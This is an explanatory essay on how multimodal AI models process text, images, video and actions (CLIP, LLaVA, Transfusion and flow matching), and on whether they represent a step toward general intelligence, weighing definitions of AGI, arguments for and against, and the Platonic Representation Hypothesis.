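# Do multimodal AI models represent a step toward general intelligence?

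## How a model maps between text, images and other outputs

Multimodal models are machine-learning models that take in or produce more than one kind of data. Researchers call each kind a modality, and the usual ones are text, images, video, sound and robot movements. The most common type of multimodal model, the vision-language model, takes images and text as input and produces text. Others generate images or video, or control a robot arm.

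Until a few years ago, separate programs handled text, images and other outputs. A typical vision system could only sort photographs into a fixed list of categories. Some researchers see models that handle several modalities at once as a sign that machine learning is becoming general, which means, roughly, competent across the whole range of intellectual tasks. Others think the same narrow pattern matching now has more kinds of input and output. On the hopeful side, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Language Modeling* that text is only a lossy record of reality and that models should learn from the visual world directly. Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual General Intelligence*, a white paper by computer-vision researchers, that the matter is difficult to settle because when a vision system and a language model work together, it is hard to tell which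 abilities come from visual experience and which from language. The difficulty depends a good deal on how the developers built the model.

### One picture and one question

Nearly all current models are built on the transformer, a type of neural network that processes sequences. Its input must be a sequence of equal-length lists of numbers, so it cannot work on letters or pixels directly. If a model receives a photograph of a dog on a red sofa, 224 pixels wide and 224 pixels high, and the question "What colour is the sofa?", it must first convert both into that form.

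Text is easy to convert into numbers. A small program cuts it into tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 entries in Meta's Llama 3). The model looks up each token in a table that has one row of numbers for each vocabulary entry. Each row is an embedding, a list of numbers that the model uses to represent a piece of input. Training adjusts the rows, and words that occur in similar contexts tend to end up with similar embeddings.

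Pictures have no vocabulary. The solution that caught on came from a Google team, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, who cut the image into square patches and treated each patch as a token. An image of height $H$ and width $W$, cut into patches of side $P$, gives

$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

tokens. With 14-pixel patches the dog photograph gives 224 × 224 / 196 = 256 of them, in 16 rows of 16. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels with three colour values apiece, or 588 numbers, and a matrix learned in training converts those 588 numbers into an embedding of the standard length. The model then adds a second learned list, which marks the patch's position. At the start of training these position lists contain no information about which patch lies above which, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues note, so the network has to pick up even the two-dimensional layout of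 a picture from data.

The patch embeddings then go through the layers of an encoder, the part of a model that turns raw data into embeddings. Each layer includes a step called attention, which mixes each token's list of numbers with the lists of other tokens, in proportions the network computes from the lists themselves. The list for a patch of plain red cloth initially represents only the cloth, but after passing through the encoder it also depends on the armrest beside the patch and the dog on top.

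The language model receives the 256 image embeddings and the handful of text embeddings as one sequence. From these it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary as the next token. If all goes well "red" comes out on top; the software appends it to the sequence and runs the model again for the token after that. For an image $v$, a question $q$ and an answer of $L$ tokens, the probability of the whole answer is therefore a product:

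$$p(y \mid v, q) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid v, q, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Training raises the probability a model gives to the correct tokens by reducing the loss, which is the sum of $-\log p$ over those tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave each one. If the correct token is "red", a model that gives it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.11.

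### CLIP and the matching of captions

CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, was the first of the designs that matter here, though it could not answer the question about the sofa. It has two separate encoders, one for images and one for text, and each produces a single embedding for the whole picture or caption. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet, so that the embedding of a picture would lie close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. Researchers call this contrastive training.

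It works in batches. From $N$ pairs the encoders produce $N$ image embeddings and $N$ text embeddings, and the program computes the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every caption $j$, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The loss for the images is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

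where $\tau$, the temperature, controls how sharply differences in similarity count. The loss for the captions has the same form with the roles of image and caption exchanged, and CLIP's loss is the average of the two.

A batch of three makes this concrete. Suppose that, partway through training, the similarities stand as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | "a dog on a sofa" | "a bicycle in the rain" | "a bowl of soup" |
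|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Photo of the soup | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

With a temperature of 0.1, the bicycle photo's row becomes 2, 6 and 5. The exponentials are 7.4, 403.4 and 148.4, so the right caption has a probability of 403.4/559.2, or 0.72, and the loss for that row is 0.33. The right captions for the dog and soup photos each have a probability of about 0.99, so those rows add almost nothing to the loss. The average loss is 0.11 over the rows and 0.07 over the columns, which match captions to photos. The loss for the batch is the average of the two, 0.09. Encoders that scored all nine combinations equally would have a loss of log 3, or 1.10. Most of the remaining loss comes from the bicycle photo lying too near the soup caption, so the next adjustment to the two encoders will mainly push those apart.

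CLIP was trained on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, so each batch contained more than a billion wrong combinations of image and caption. Radford and colleagues had first tried training the network to write out each caption, but gave this up because it was slow. The network learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than with a cruder method that predicted the caption's words in no particular order. Matching images to captions instead of predicting words made learning another four times faster.

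CLIP classifies a photograph by embedding the names of the possible categories as text and picking the one whose embedding is nearest to the photograph's. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, an image classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images on which ResNet-50 was trained. But CLIP only outputs scores, so it cannot write a sentence of its own, and someone has to supply descriptions such as "a red sofa" and "a blue sofa" for it to choose between. Its lasting role has been as a component of later models, many of which use its image encoder or a successor such as Google's SigLIP 2.

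### Adapters for a finished language model

By 2022 there were good image encoders and good language models, and connecting them was cheaper than training a new model from scratch. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind model built this way. DeepMind kept both networks frozen, meaning that training no longer changed their numerical weights, and trained only new parts that connected them. Parts that convert an encoder's output into something a language model can use are called adapters.

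Flamingo's adapter has two stages. The first compresses any number of image embeddings into exactly 64. The second is a set of new layers, inserted between the language model's existing layers, through which the text embeddings take in information from those 64. The new layers started with random numbers, which could have severely disrupted a language model that had been very expensive to train. So the team multiplied each new layer's output by $\tanh(\alpha)$, with $\alpha$ set to 0 at the start. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, Flamingo began training as exactly the text-only model it came from, and visual information entered only as $\alpha$ moved away from zero. The largest version had 80 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and was built around a language model of 70 billion.

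A year later Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, showed how little of this machinery one needs. Their model, LLaVA, takes the embeddings $Z$ from CLIP's frozen image encoder and multiplies them by a single matrix $W$:

$$H = WZ$$

The adapter's output embeddings have the same length as word embeddings and go directly into the sequence next to the words. *X-LLaVA* (2024), which describes a bilingual model with the same design, reports that the adapter in the next version, LLaVA-1.5, turns 576 image embeddings of 1,024 numbers each into 576 embeddings of 5,120 numbers each.

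Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two steps. In the first, they adjusted only $W$, using 595,000 images with captions; they compare this to fitting the frozen language model with a tokenizer for pictures. In the second, they adjusted $W$ and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of instructions and good responses. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote these examples. The researchers gave it captions and the coordinates of boxes around the objects in each picture, and instructed it to answer as if it were looking at the image. Its answers were not necessarily wrong, but they contain little that was not already in the captions and boxes. If no caption mentioned the colour of a sofa, for example, GPT-4 could not reliably state it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to the second training step rather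 than to the architecture.

The puzzle that Kataoka and colleagues raise is hardest to resolve for models of this kind, because the language model was trained on a vast amount of text about dogs and sofas before it received any image embeddings.

### Joint training from the start

The alternative, early fusion, is to mix images into the training data from the beginning, so that the representations of both modalities develop side by side. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, calls the adapter route late fusion and criticises it for forcing rich visual signals into a space that language has already shaped. In early fusion, the sequence that enters the transformer can look the same as in LLaVA, with patches followed by words, but the weights have been trained on both images and text from the start. Developers often advertise such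 models as "natively multimodal".

Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, train their transformer from scratch on text, video and captioned images. By default, however, every image first passes through SigLIP 2, a frozen encoder already trained on images paired with language, so captions influence the image embeddings before joint training begins. When the team instead fed in raw pixels, in 14-by-14 patches, the model generated worse images, but its accuracy in answering questions about images fell only a little. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a released Google model, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, that has no separate encoder and takes in raw image patches and raw audio.

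Some of the weights serve only one modality. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward step, which processes every token separately. Tong and colleagues use one set of feed-forward weights for text tokens and another for image tokens, because this improves both kinds of output. Their default model has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them for any given token. About 0.8 billion are therefore for text alone, 0.8 billion for images alone and 0.7 billion for both, so even within a single network, the two modalities share less than half of the parameters that either one uses. Whether joint training makes the model better at anything is a separate question that has to be tested by experiment.

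### Models that also generate images

The models described so far output text or scores. A unified model is a single model trained to interpret images, generate them, and write text. Next-token prediction is hard to extend to image generation because it chooses from a finite list, such as a list of words, while a patch of an image can take endlessly many values.

One way for a model to handle images is to convert them into strings of code numbers, which it can predict as if they were words. Chameleon did this by replacing each piece of an image with the closest match in a learned codebook, which loses detail. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) later kept the image pieces as continuous numbers in *Transfusion*, and trained one transformer with two losses, next-token prediction for text and diffusion for images.

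Diffusion means learning to remove noise. An image is first compressed by a separate network, which might represent every square of 8 by 8 pixels by 8 numbers. During training the program takes the compressed image $x_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\, \epsilon$$

The factor $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from near 1, where the image is almost clean, to near 0, where almost nothing but noise is left. The transformer receives the mixture, together with any text before it, and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is the squared error of that estimate, and the total is

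$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}}$$

with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Two markers, one before an image and one after it, separate the patches from the surrounding text. The rules of attention differ too. A word can draw only on what came before it, since otherwise the network could copy the answer, whereas the patches of one image can all draw on each other.

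When a user asks such a model for a picture of a dog on a red sofa, it generates text token by token until it produces the marker that opens an image. The program then appends as many patches of pure noise as the picture needs and switches the model from generating text to removing noise. At each step, the transformer estimates the noise, and the program subtracts part of it and replaces the old patches with the cleaner ones. A closing marker follows the finished patches, and the model returns to generating text. A decoder turns the patches into pixels.

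Zhou and colleagues compared Transfusion with Chameleon's method under matched conditions. Transfusion reached the same image quality with less than a third of the computation and, more surprisingly, did equally well on text with 50 to 60 percent as much. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters. Both Meta studies from 2026 build on this framework but use flow matching instead of the original form of diffusion.

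Flow matching is the simpler of the two to picture. It draws a straight line from noise $\epsilon$ to the clean image $z_0$,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,\epsilon + t\, z_0$$

and trains the network to predict the direction of travel, $z_0 - \epsilon$. Say that one number in the compressed image should be 3 and the noise happens to be −1. A quarter of the way along, at $t = 0.25$, the mixture is 0, and the correct prediction there, as everywhere on the line, is 4. To generate an image, the program starts from noise and follows the predictions in small steps. Tong and colleagues use 25, so with equal steps and perfect predictions this number would rise by 0.16 each time until it reached 3.

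A unified model may still represent images in two formats. Several well-known models, including Janus and BAGEL, read images through an encoder like SigLIP 2 but generate them in the compressed format of a different network. Tong and colleagues use one format for both. Their model denoises directly in SigLIP 2's embeddings, and a separate decoder turns the result into pixels. In their measurements, this beat the usual compressed formats at both interpreting and generating images, contrary to a widespread assumption that generation needed its own format.

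### Video and robot movements

Models handle video mostly as they handle images, but with longer sequences. Tong and colleagues sample one frame per second and encode each frame as a separate image, so at 256 tokens a frame, a minute of video takes 15,360 tokens. Each patch can attend to patches in its own frame and in earlier frames but not in later ones, which lets the model generate a clip by denoising one frame after another. Dedicated image and video generators also mostly use diffusion on compressed data, which Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* describes as the de facto standard.

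A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Developers usually start with a trained vision-language model. *LLaRA* (2024), for instance, starts with a trained LLaVA and further trains its adapter and language model on robot data rewritten as instructions and responses. Models can also take actions as input. Tong and colleagues write navigation commands as ordinary text tokens and have their model generate the view the camera would show after the move.

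### What the leading models of late 2026 take in and produce

Google's general-purpose models accept more modalities than they produce. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, for the company's top model of November 2025, lists text, images, audio and video as inputs and only text as output. Gemini Omni Flash, from May 2026, accepts the same four and generates and edits video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes it as a step toward models that make anything from any input, and as a combination of Gemini's intelligence with the company's generative media models. That description does not make clear how much a single network does. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* still listed separate models for images, speech, music, video and robotics, alongside the new flagship Gemini 4 Argon.

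OpenAI's flagship has a narrower range. According to OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra*, the model takes text and images and produces text, while audio and video are "not supported" as input or output. Developers can still get a picture from Astra because it can call an image generation tool. OpenAI's guide *Image generation* explains that this tool runs on a different family, the GPT Image models, and that the main model decides when to use it. Customers can also call the image models directly, and OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* lists a fast version and a more precise one to choose from.

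A test of abilities across modalities may measure one model or several, depending on how the system is built. Someone who asks Astra to draw a floor plan and then explain it in words is testing two models that exchange a prompt and image files. In a unified model like Transfusion, the same transformer would do both tasks.

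## What general intelligence means and what would count as a step toward it

Whether it matters that an answer came from one network or several depends on what general intelligence is, and researchers disagree about that. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote of GPT-6 Astra that "AGI [artificial general intelligence] has arrived". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* recounts that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of such claims, answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Many definitions exist, but they differ a good deal on whether a system needs to see or hear at all.

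### Sight and sound in the main definitions

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) gives an influential definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. The definition does not refer to modalities. It considers how much skill a system gains over a range of tasks, given what its developers built in, how much practice it had and how different the new tasks are from the old ones. Two models might both learn to read an unfamiliar kind of circuit diagram with 80 percent accuracy, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. They would have equal skill, but the first would be far more intelligent in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, accordingly defines AGI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

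Chollet argues that skill at a particular task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range. Nobody is born knowing chess, for example, so a person who plays well must have learned it with abilities that would also be useful for other things. A chess program may have no ability except chess, because its programmers used their own intelligence to write it. Captioning photographs and transcribing speech are also particular tasks, so by this standard, adding them to a language model counts as a step toward general intelligence only if the model can then learn other things from fewer examples.

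Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, take nearly the opposite approach and give modalities a fixed share of a score. They define AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of cognitive ability. To measure that, they borrow ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built on a century of statistical analysis of human test results. Each ability is worth 10 percent. Visual processing is one of the ten and auditory processing another, and most of working memory also involves images or sound:

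| Ability | Maximum (%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Visual generation | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Visual reasoning, such as mental rotation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Spatial scanning, such as tracing a path through a maze | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Visual working memory | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Auditory working memory | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-modal working memory | 2 | 0 | 1 |
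| Sum of these rows | 28 | 0 | 12 |

Over all ten abilities, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Images and sound account for 12 of the 30 points gained. A flawless text-only system could reach at most 72 percent, and in practice somewhat less, because some of the long-term memory and speed tests also use images or sound. Both models are now old, but in August 2026 the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only these two scores.

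Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring weights are choices, and some are debatable. A system earns more points for generating pictures than for reasoning about them. It earns none for motor skills or touch, because the researchers want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs.

Google DeepMind has proposed two frameworks. One of them, from *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), rates a system on performance, which is how well it does a task compared with people, and on generality, which is the range of tasks it can do at that level. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills or knowing when to ask a person for clarification. Having a body would make a system more general, but the framework does not require it. *Towards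 Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places the 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini at Level 1, "Emerging AGI", which means they equal or somewhat outdo an unskilled person. The framework has only two grades of generality, narrow and general, so a text-only model and a model that also handles pictures and speech can receive the same generality rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two grades and propose five, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026).

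The later framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), lists ten cognitive faculties, including perception and generation. The researchers treat text as a modality in its own right, since language models receive it directly as tokens while people have to see, hear or feel it. They suspect that a system can behave intelligently without perceiving every modality, though each extra one would probably bring some benefit. They also want to measure separately how well a system integrates information from each combination of modalities, which for sight, sound and text means three pairs and one triple.

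AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig prefer a scorecard with many dimensions to a yes-or-no verdict. Their scorecard's dimensions are topics, tasks, modalities, languages and instructability, according to *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), which collects definitions of AGI. *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (Spiegel, 2025) takes a much stricter view, requiring a truly general system to also solve physical problems such as fixing a car or cooking a meal. A model that scores perfectly on images and sound could still fail that requirement.

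### Three senses of "step"

People who call multimodal models a step toward general intelligence may mean that the models have gained a component it needs. On this view, general intelligence requires sight and hearing, which language models once lacked and now partly have. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) take this view in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, which counts support for images and audio among GPT-5's main improvements over GPT-4. They think most of what is still missing is a matter of ordinary engineering, but that continual learning needs a breakthrough. Adam Khoja, a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, puts the chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95 percent at 50 percent by the end of 2028 and 80 percent by the end of 2030.

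How much a new component is worth depends on how one adds components up. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the plain average because excellence in one domain can make up for failure in another. He uses a family of averages instead. For $n$ ability scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

$M_p$ is the ordinary average when $p = 1$, approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, and is the harmonic mean when $p = -1$. The lower $p$ is, the more a weak score drags down the result. Fourati's measure is the area under the curve of $M_p$ over a range of $p$.

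A hypothetical system with only two abilities might score 0.9 for language and 0.1 for vision. Its ordinary average would be 0.5 and its harmonic mean 0.18. Raising language to 1.0 or vision to 0.2 would lift the ordinary average to 0.55. The harmonic mean would stay at about 0.18 if language improved, but rise to 0.33 if vision did. Under the harmonic mean, adding vision to a fluent language model therefore raises the score far more than making it more fluent. But a zero for any ability makes both the harmonic and geometric means zero. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage, so both of its means are zero regardless of its vision score.

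A "step" can also mean new evidence that what a model learns is not tied to one form of data. The usual sign of this is cross-modal generalisation, in which a model uses in one modality what it learned in another. This can occur without any new component. Liang (2026), in *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence*, cites work in which models trained on one modality encode information about others, including language models that have some information about how things look without ever having processed an image. A developer can also add a component without providing such evidence, for instance by attaching a separate speech recogniser to a chatbot.

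The most ambitious claim is that multimodal models open a path that leads to general intelligence if developers keep following it. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind makes a similar claim for vision. He reports that Google's video generator Veo 3 can do many visual tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and he expects video models to develop as language models did between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. His goal is a system that solves any visual task, which is less than AGI. Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg disagrees in the same white paper. He writes that today's visual systems are "not general in the way that matters" because they stop learning after release, and he thinks it obvious that a bigger transformer trained in the current way will not change that.

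The claim that multimodal models are on a path to general intelligence is harder to test than the other two because it concerns models that do not exist yet. The closest available evidence is the trend in how much of what models learn from one modality carries over to another as they grow and add modalities. A rising trend would support the claim, and a flat one would count against it.

### Forty narrow models behind one window

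Suppose a company sells two products with identical chat windows. The first is a single network trained on text, images and sound together. The second is a bundle of forty narrow models, such as one that captions photographs, one that transcribes speech and one that solves equations, plus a small program that reads each request and forwards it to one of them. The two products have given the same outputs on every test anyone has run. Is either one closer to general intelligence than the other?

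For Morris and colleagues, neither is, since they rate what a system can do and disregard how it does it. Burnell and colleagues likewise want to test a system as a whole, including its built-in tools and modules. They note that the human brain has modules too, and that companies often do not disclose what is inside their products. They admit that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, which is a little like concluding that people become more intelligent when they pick up a calculator. A history quiz also no longer measures a system's memory if the system is allowed to search the internet.

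The two products would also tie under the scoring rules of Hendrycks and colleagues, but these researchers warn that using a strength to cover for a weakness can create a brittle illusion of general capability. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". For example, a model may rely on a very long input window because it has no long-term memory. The researchers also recommend rewording test questions to check models whose developers trained them on the test. Rewording them would also be a sensible first attempt to tell the bundle from the single network.

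Chollet would ask where the system's skill came from. He distinguishes handling situations new to the system from handling situations new to both the system and its developers. Only the second excludes whatever the developers worked out in advance. If engineers foresaw every type of request and built a model for each, the bundle's skill reflects their intelligence. If the bundle also handles requests that no one foresaw well, something in it generalises, and "narrow" is the wrong word for it.

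It therefore matters how far the match extends. Suppose a user types that a "brellin" is a jug with two spouts and a square base, uploads a photograph of a crowded shelf, and asks where the brellin is. The single network can in principle relate the new word directly to the embeddings of the photograph. In the bundle, one model has to pass the definition to another, which works if somebody built a channel between them and the content survives the transfer. A channel that carries only words can easily convey "two spouts and a square base", but it would lose most of the exact look of a person's handwriting.

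Both products have the component, since both answer questions about pictures. The bundle is not evidence that learning can extend beyond the form of its data, because each of its models learned from its own kind of data and engineers connected them. Nor can we tell from equal scores today whether either product is a path to general intelligence, since that depends on what further training would do. Training on a million new photographs would improve one or two of the bundle's forty models. In the single network, it might also improve answers to text-only questions, or it might have no effect on them.

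A bundle of separate models is still not necessarily a worse product than a unified model. Liang notes that unified models can be bad at combining familiar parts in new ways and are difficult to interpret and control, which is one reason researchers also build modular systems. Spiegel has no hope for a "Frankenstein AGI" sewn together from models of separate domains, and would not be much more optimistic about a single network if it still had a separate encoder and decoder for each modality.

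### The case for a real step

The favourable argument has three premises:

1. An ability is general only if it does not depend on the form in which a problem arrives.
2. A model that uses in one modality what it learned in another has an ability of this kind.
3. Current multimodal models do use in one modality what they learned in another.

It follows that current multimodal models have some of the ability that general intelligence requires, which makes their development a real step.

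People commonly expect understanding to carry over between formats. Someone who understands a train timetable, for example, can use it in print, over the telephone or as a diagram on a wall. Burnell and colleagues similarly want each faculty tested in several formats, including text-only and multimodal ones, because the quirks of a single format can inflate or depress a score. They also propose that an AGI should understand text input at least as well as a person reading the same text on a page. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's scorecard includes modality as a dimension, which fits the same expectation, although a list of the modalities a model accepts does not show that its abilities carry over between them.

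The argument linking cross-modal generalisation to generality is that it requires a model to have learned more than which words follow which. If a model learned from sentences that herons stand still in shallow water, and uses this to work out which blurred shape in a photograph is the heron, then some of what it learned must be about herons, or at least about something that sentences and photographs have in common.

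Whether current models do this is an empirical question, and supporters rely on findings like those in Liang's survey. Besides the visual information in language models, the survey mentions abilities in robotics and planning, and common sense about social situations, all in models with no sensory experience of any of these.

### The case against

The sceptical argument also has three premises:

1. An ability that depends on the form of a problem is narrow, however many forms it covers.
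2. The abilities of current multimodal models depend on form in this way.
3. More modalities and more scale do not remove the dependence.

If all three hold, multimodal models are collections of narrow abilities, and making the models bigger, with more inputs and outputs, does not lead to general intelligence.

Handling more kinds of input does not necessarily make a model more flexible. Chollet makes a related point about tests, arguing that even a large and varied set of tasks fails to measure flexibility if the developers know the tasks beforehand. Similarly, training a model on images prepares it for image tasks, so good results on them are to be expected.

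Spiegel gives a structural reason to think that models depend on form. Multimodal models put sentences and pictures into a shared space of embeddings, which may resemble a space of concepts but leaves out much of the detail, so separate decoders for each modality have to fill it in. He argues that as long as developers train the encoders and decoders on goals specific to one modality, the "meaning" of a concept will be scattered across the system and may differ between modalities. Khoja and Hiscott also report test evidence of this dependence. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test made of visual puzzles, when they received the puzzles as written descriptions rather than pictures.

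The premise about scale divides people who agree on the rest. Khoja and Hiscott attribute the gap on Raven's puzzles to poor perception and expect ordinary engineering to narrow it, so they accept the dependence but think it is temporary. Spiegel thinks it will last. He argues that training on the finished products of human culture teaches a model to copy human concepts rather than form its own, and that adding modalities trained the same way only gives it more to copy. Asano's objection to systems that stop learning also bears on this premise. According to Khoja and Hiscott, Yann LeCun has argued that an intuitive grasp of how the physical world behaves may need more fundamental advances.

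Some well-known figures do not fit neatly on either side. Marcus co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, which counts better vision and hearing directly as progress, but he still rejects the claim that AGI has arrived. Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts because he has since turned to ten requirements of his own, which he set out in a bet. According to Khoja and Hiscott, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named memory as a key missing ability in August 2025, a view that is compatible with either argument.

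The two arguments start from almost the same premise, that a general ability should not depend on the form in which information is presented. Their factual premises can also both be true, since a model may apply the names of birds learned from text to photographs and still score thirty points lower when a puzzle is presented as a picture. How much carries over between forms, and whether that amount grows, therefore matters more than whether anything carries over at all. The conclusions are also compatible up to a point, because the favourable argument is about evidence of general intelligence, while the sceptical one denies that multimodal models are a path to it.

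The psychologist Alison Gopnik rejects the shared premise. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she says in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* In her view, different problems call for different abilities, and these can interfere with each other. Young children, for example, learn quickly and flexibly, which is partly why they are poor long-term planners. If she is right, every mind's performance depends to some degree on the form of the problem, and we can only ask whether a model's performance depends on it more than a person's does.

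### What "pattern matching" means

Sceptics often say that the models are only matching patterns. In a loose sense every learner does this, including people, so the claim needs a definition of pattern matching under which it could be false.

Chollet's scale of generalisation provides most of what is needed to judge whether a system is a step toward general intelligence. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind, such as telling cats from dogs in photographs like those used for training. Broad generalisation extends to a whole category of tasks and to situations the developers could not foresee. His examples include a domestic robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he knew of no example outside biology.

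The other concept is the shortcut, a regularity that lets a model answer test questions correctly without the ability the test is meant to measure. Geirhos describes an image classifier that answers "cow" whenever there is grass in the picture. Spiegel describes a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. It had learned rules such as "if B4 has not come up before A4, then B4 is empty", which hold in many games but not all.

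Put together, these give a definition. A model solves a task by pattern matching to the extent that its accuracy depends on regularities in its training data that can change while the correct answers stay the same. Grass is a regularity of this kind, because a cow on a beach is still a cow. Let $A$ be the model's accuracy on new examples that keep the regularity, $A'$ its accuracy on examples that break it, and $c$ the accuracy of random guessing. The dependence is then

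$$D = \frac{A - A'}{A - c}$$

which is 0 if breaking the regularity does no harm and 1 if accuracy falls all the way to chance. Say that a classifier has to decide whether or not a picture shows a cow, so that guessing gives 50 percent. If it is right 95 percent of the time on the usual backgrounds and 59 percent of the time on unusual ones, $D$ is 36/45, or 0.8. People who take the same test might go from 98 to 96 percent, for a $D$ of 0.04. (These numbers are invented.) The comparison with people answers Gopnik's point, since what counts against the model is the part of its dependence that people do not share.

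A problem's form can change while its answer stays the same. When a tester gives a model the same puzzles first in words and then in pictures, the difference in accuracy, $A - A'$, is called the modality gap. In these terms, sceptics claim that current models show a large difference in accuracy when only the form of a problem changes, and that this difference stays large as models grow.

Such a number is weak evidence unless the changed examples are new to the model, which is hard to ensure when companies keep their training data secret. It is also safer to test changes that the developers could not foresee. A developer who adds ten thousand pictures of cows on beaches to the training set will lower $D$ for beaches, but the model may be no better than before at recognizing a cow on a ship.

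The tester also has to separate failures of reasoning from failures of perception. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. The models then did much worse, possibly, Khoja and Hiscott suspect, because the models could no longer make out the picture. The tester can check for this by first asking the model to describe the picture. If the description is wrong, the model may still be reasoning well from what it misperceived. But if it describes the picture correctly and still fails a puzzle it can solve in words, its reasoning depends on how the puzzle is presented. Even a $D$ of zero would not satisfy Chollet if the model had needed billions of examples, covering every variation, to get there.

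## Do vision and language models represent the world alike?

Giving a model the same puzzle in words and in pictures shows whether its accuracy depends on the format, but not why. To find out why, researchers have compared the embeddings that a vision model computes for pictures with those that a language model computes for their captions. If the embeddings were very similar, knowledge learned from text would already be in a form that a model could use on images.

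### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different training goals, data and modalities are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In their view, a photograph and a sentence about the same street both derive from the street, so a network that becomes good enough at modelling either one also models the street itself. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. The shadows correspond to training data.

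Huh and colleagues offer several reasons to expect convergence. One is that fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so networks that learn more tasks have less room to differ. Another is that larger networks can express more representations, so two of them are more likely to both find the best one.

Researchers compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that did well on more tasks had embeddings more similar to one another. They then compared vision models with language models on captioned pictures from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its caption embeddings resembled the vision models' picture embeddings. Language models whose embeddings were more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and arithmetic.

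If the hypothesis is true, much of what networks learn does not depend on the kind of data they learn it from. That would be good evidence that learning can be general, which helps the case that multimodal models are a real step toward general intelligence. It would also explain how cross-modal generalisation is possible. But it would make adding modalities look less important, because it gives a reason to doubt that language models lacked anything essential without images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) notes that supporters of language-only training see the hypothesis as vindication, because if all modalities lead to the same representation, developers might as well use the most convenient one.

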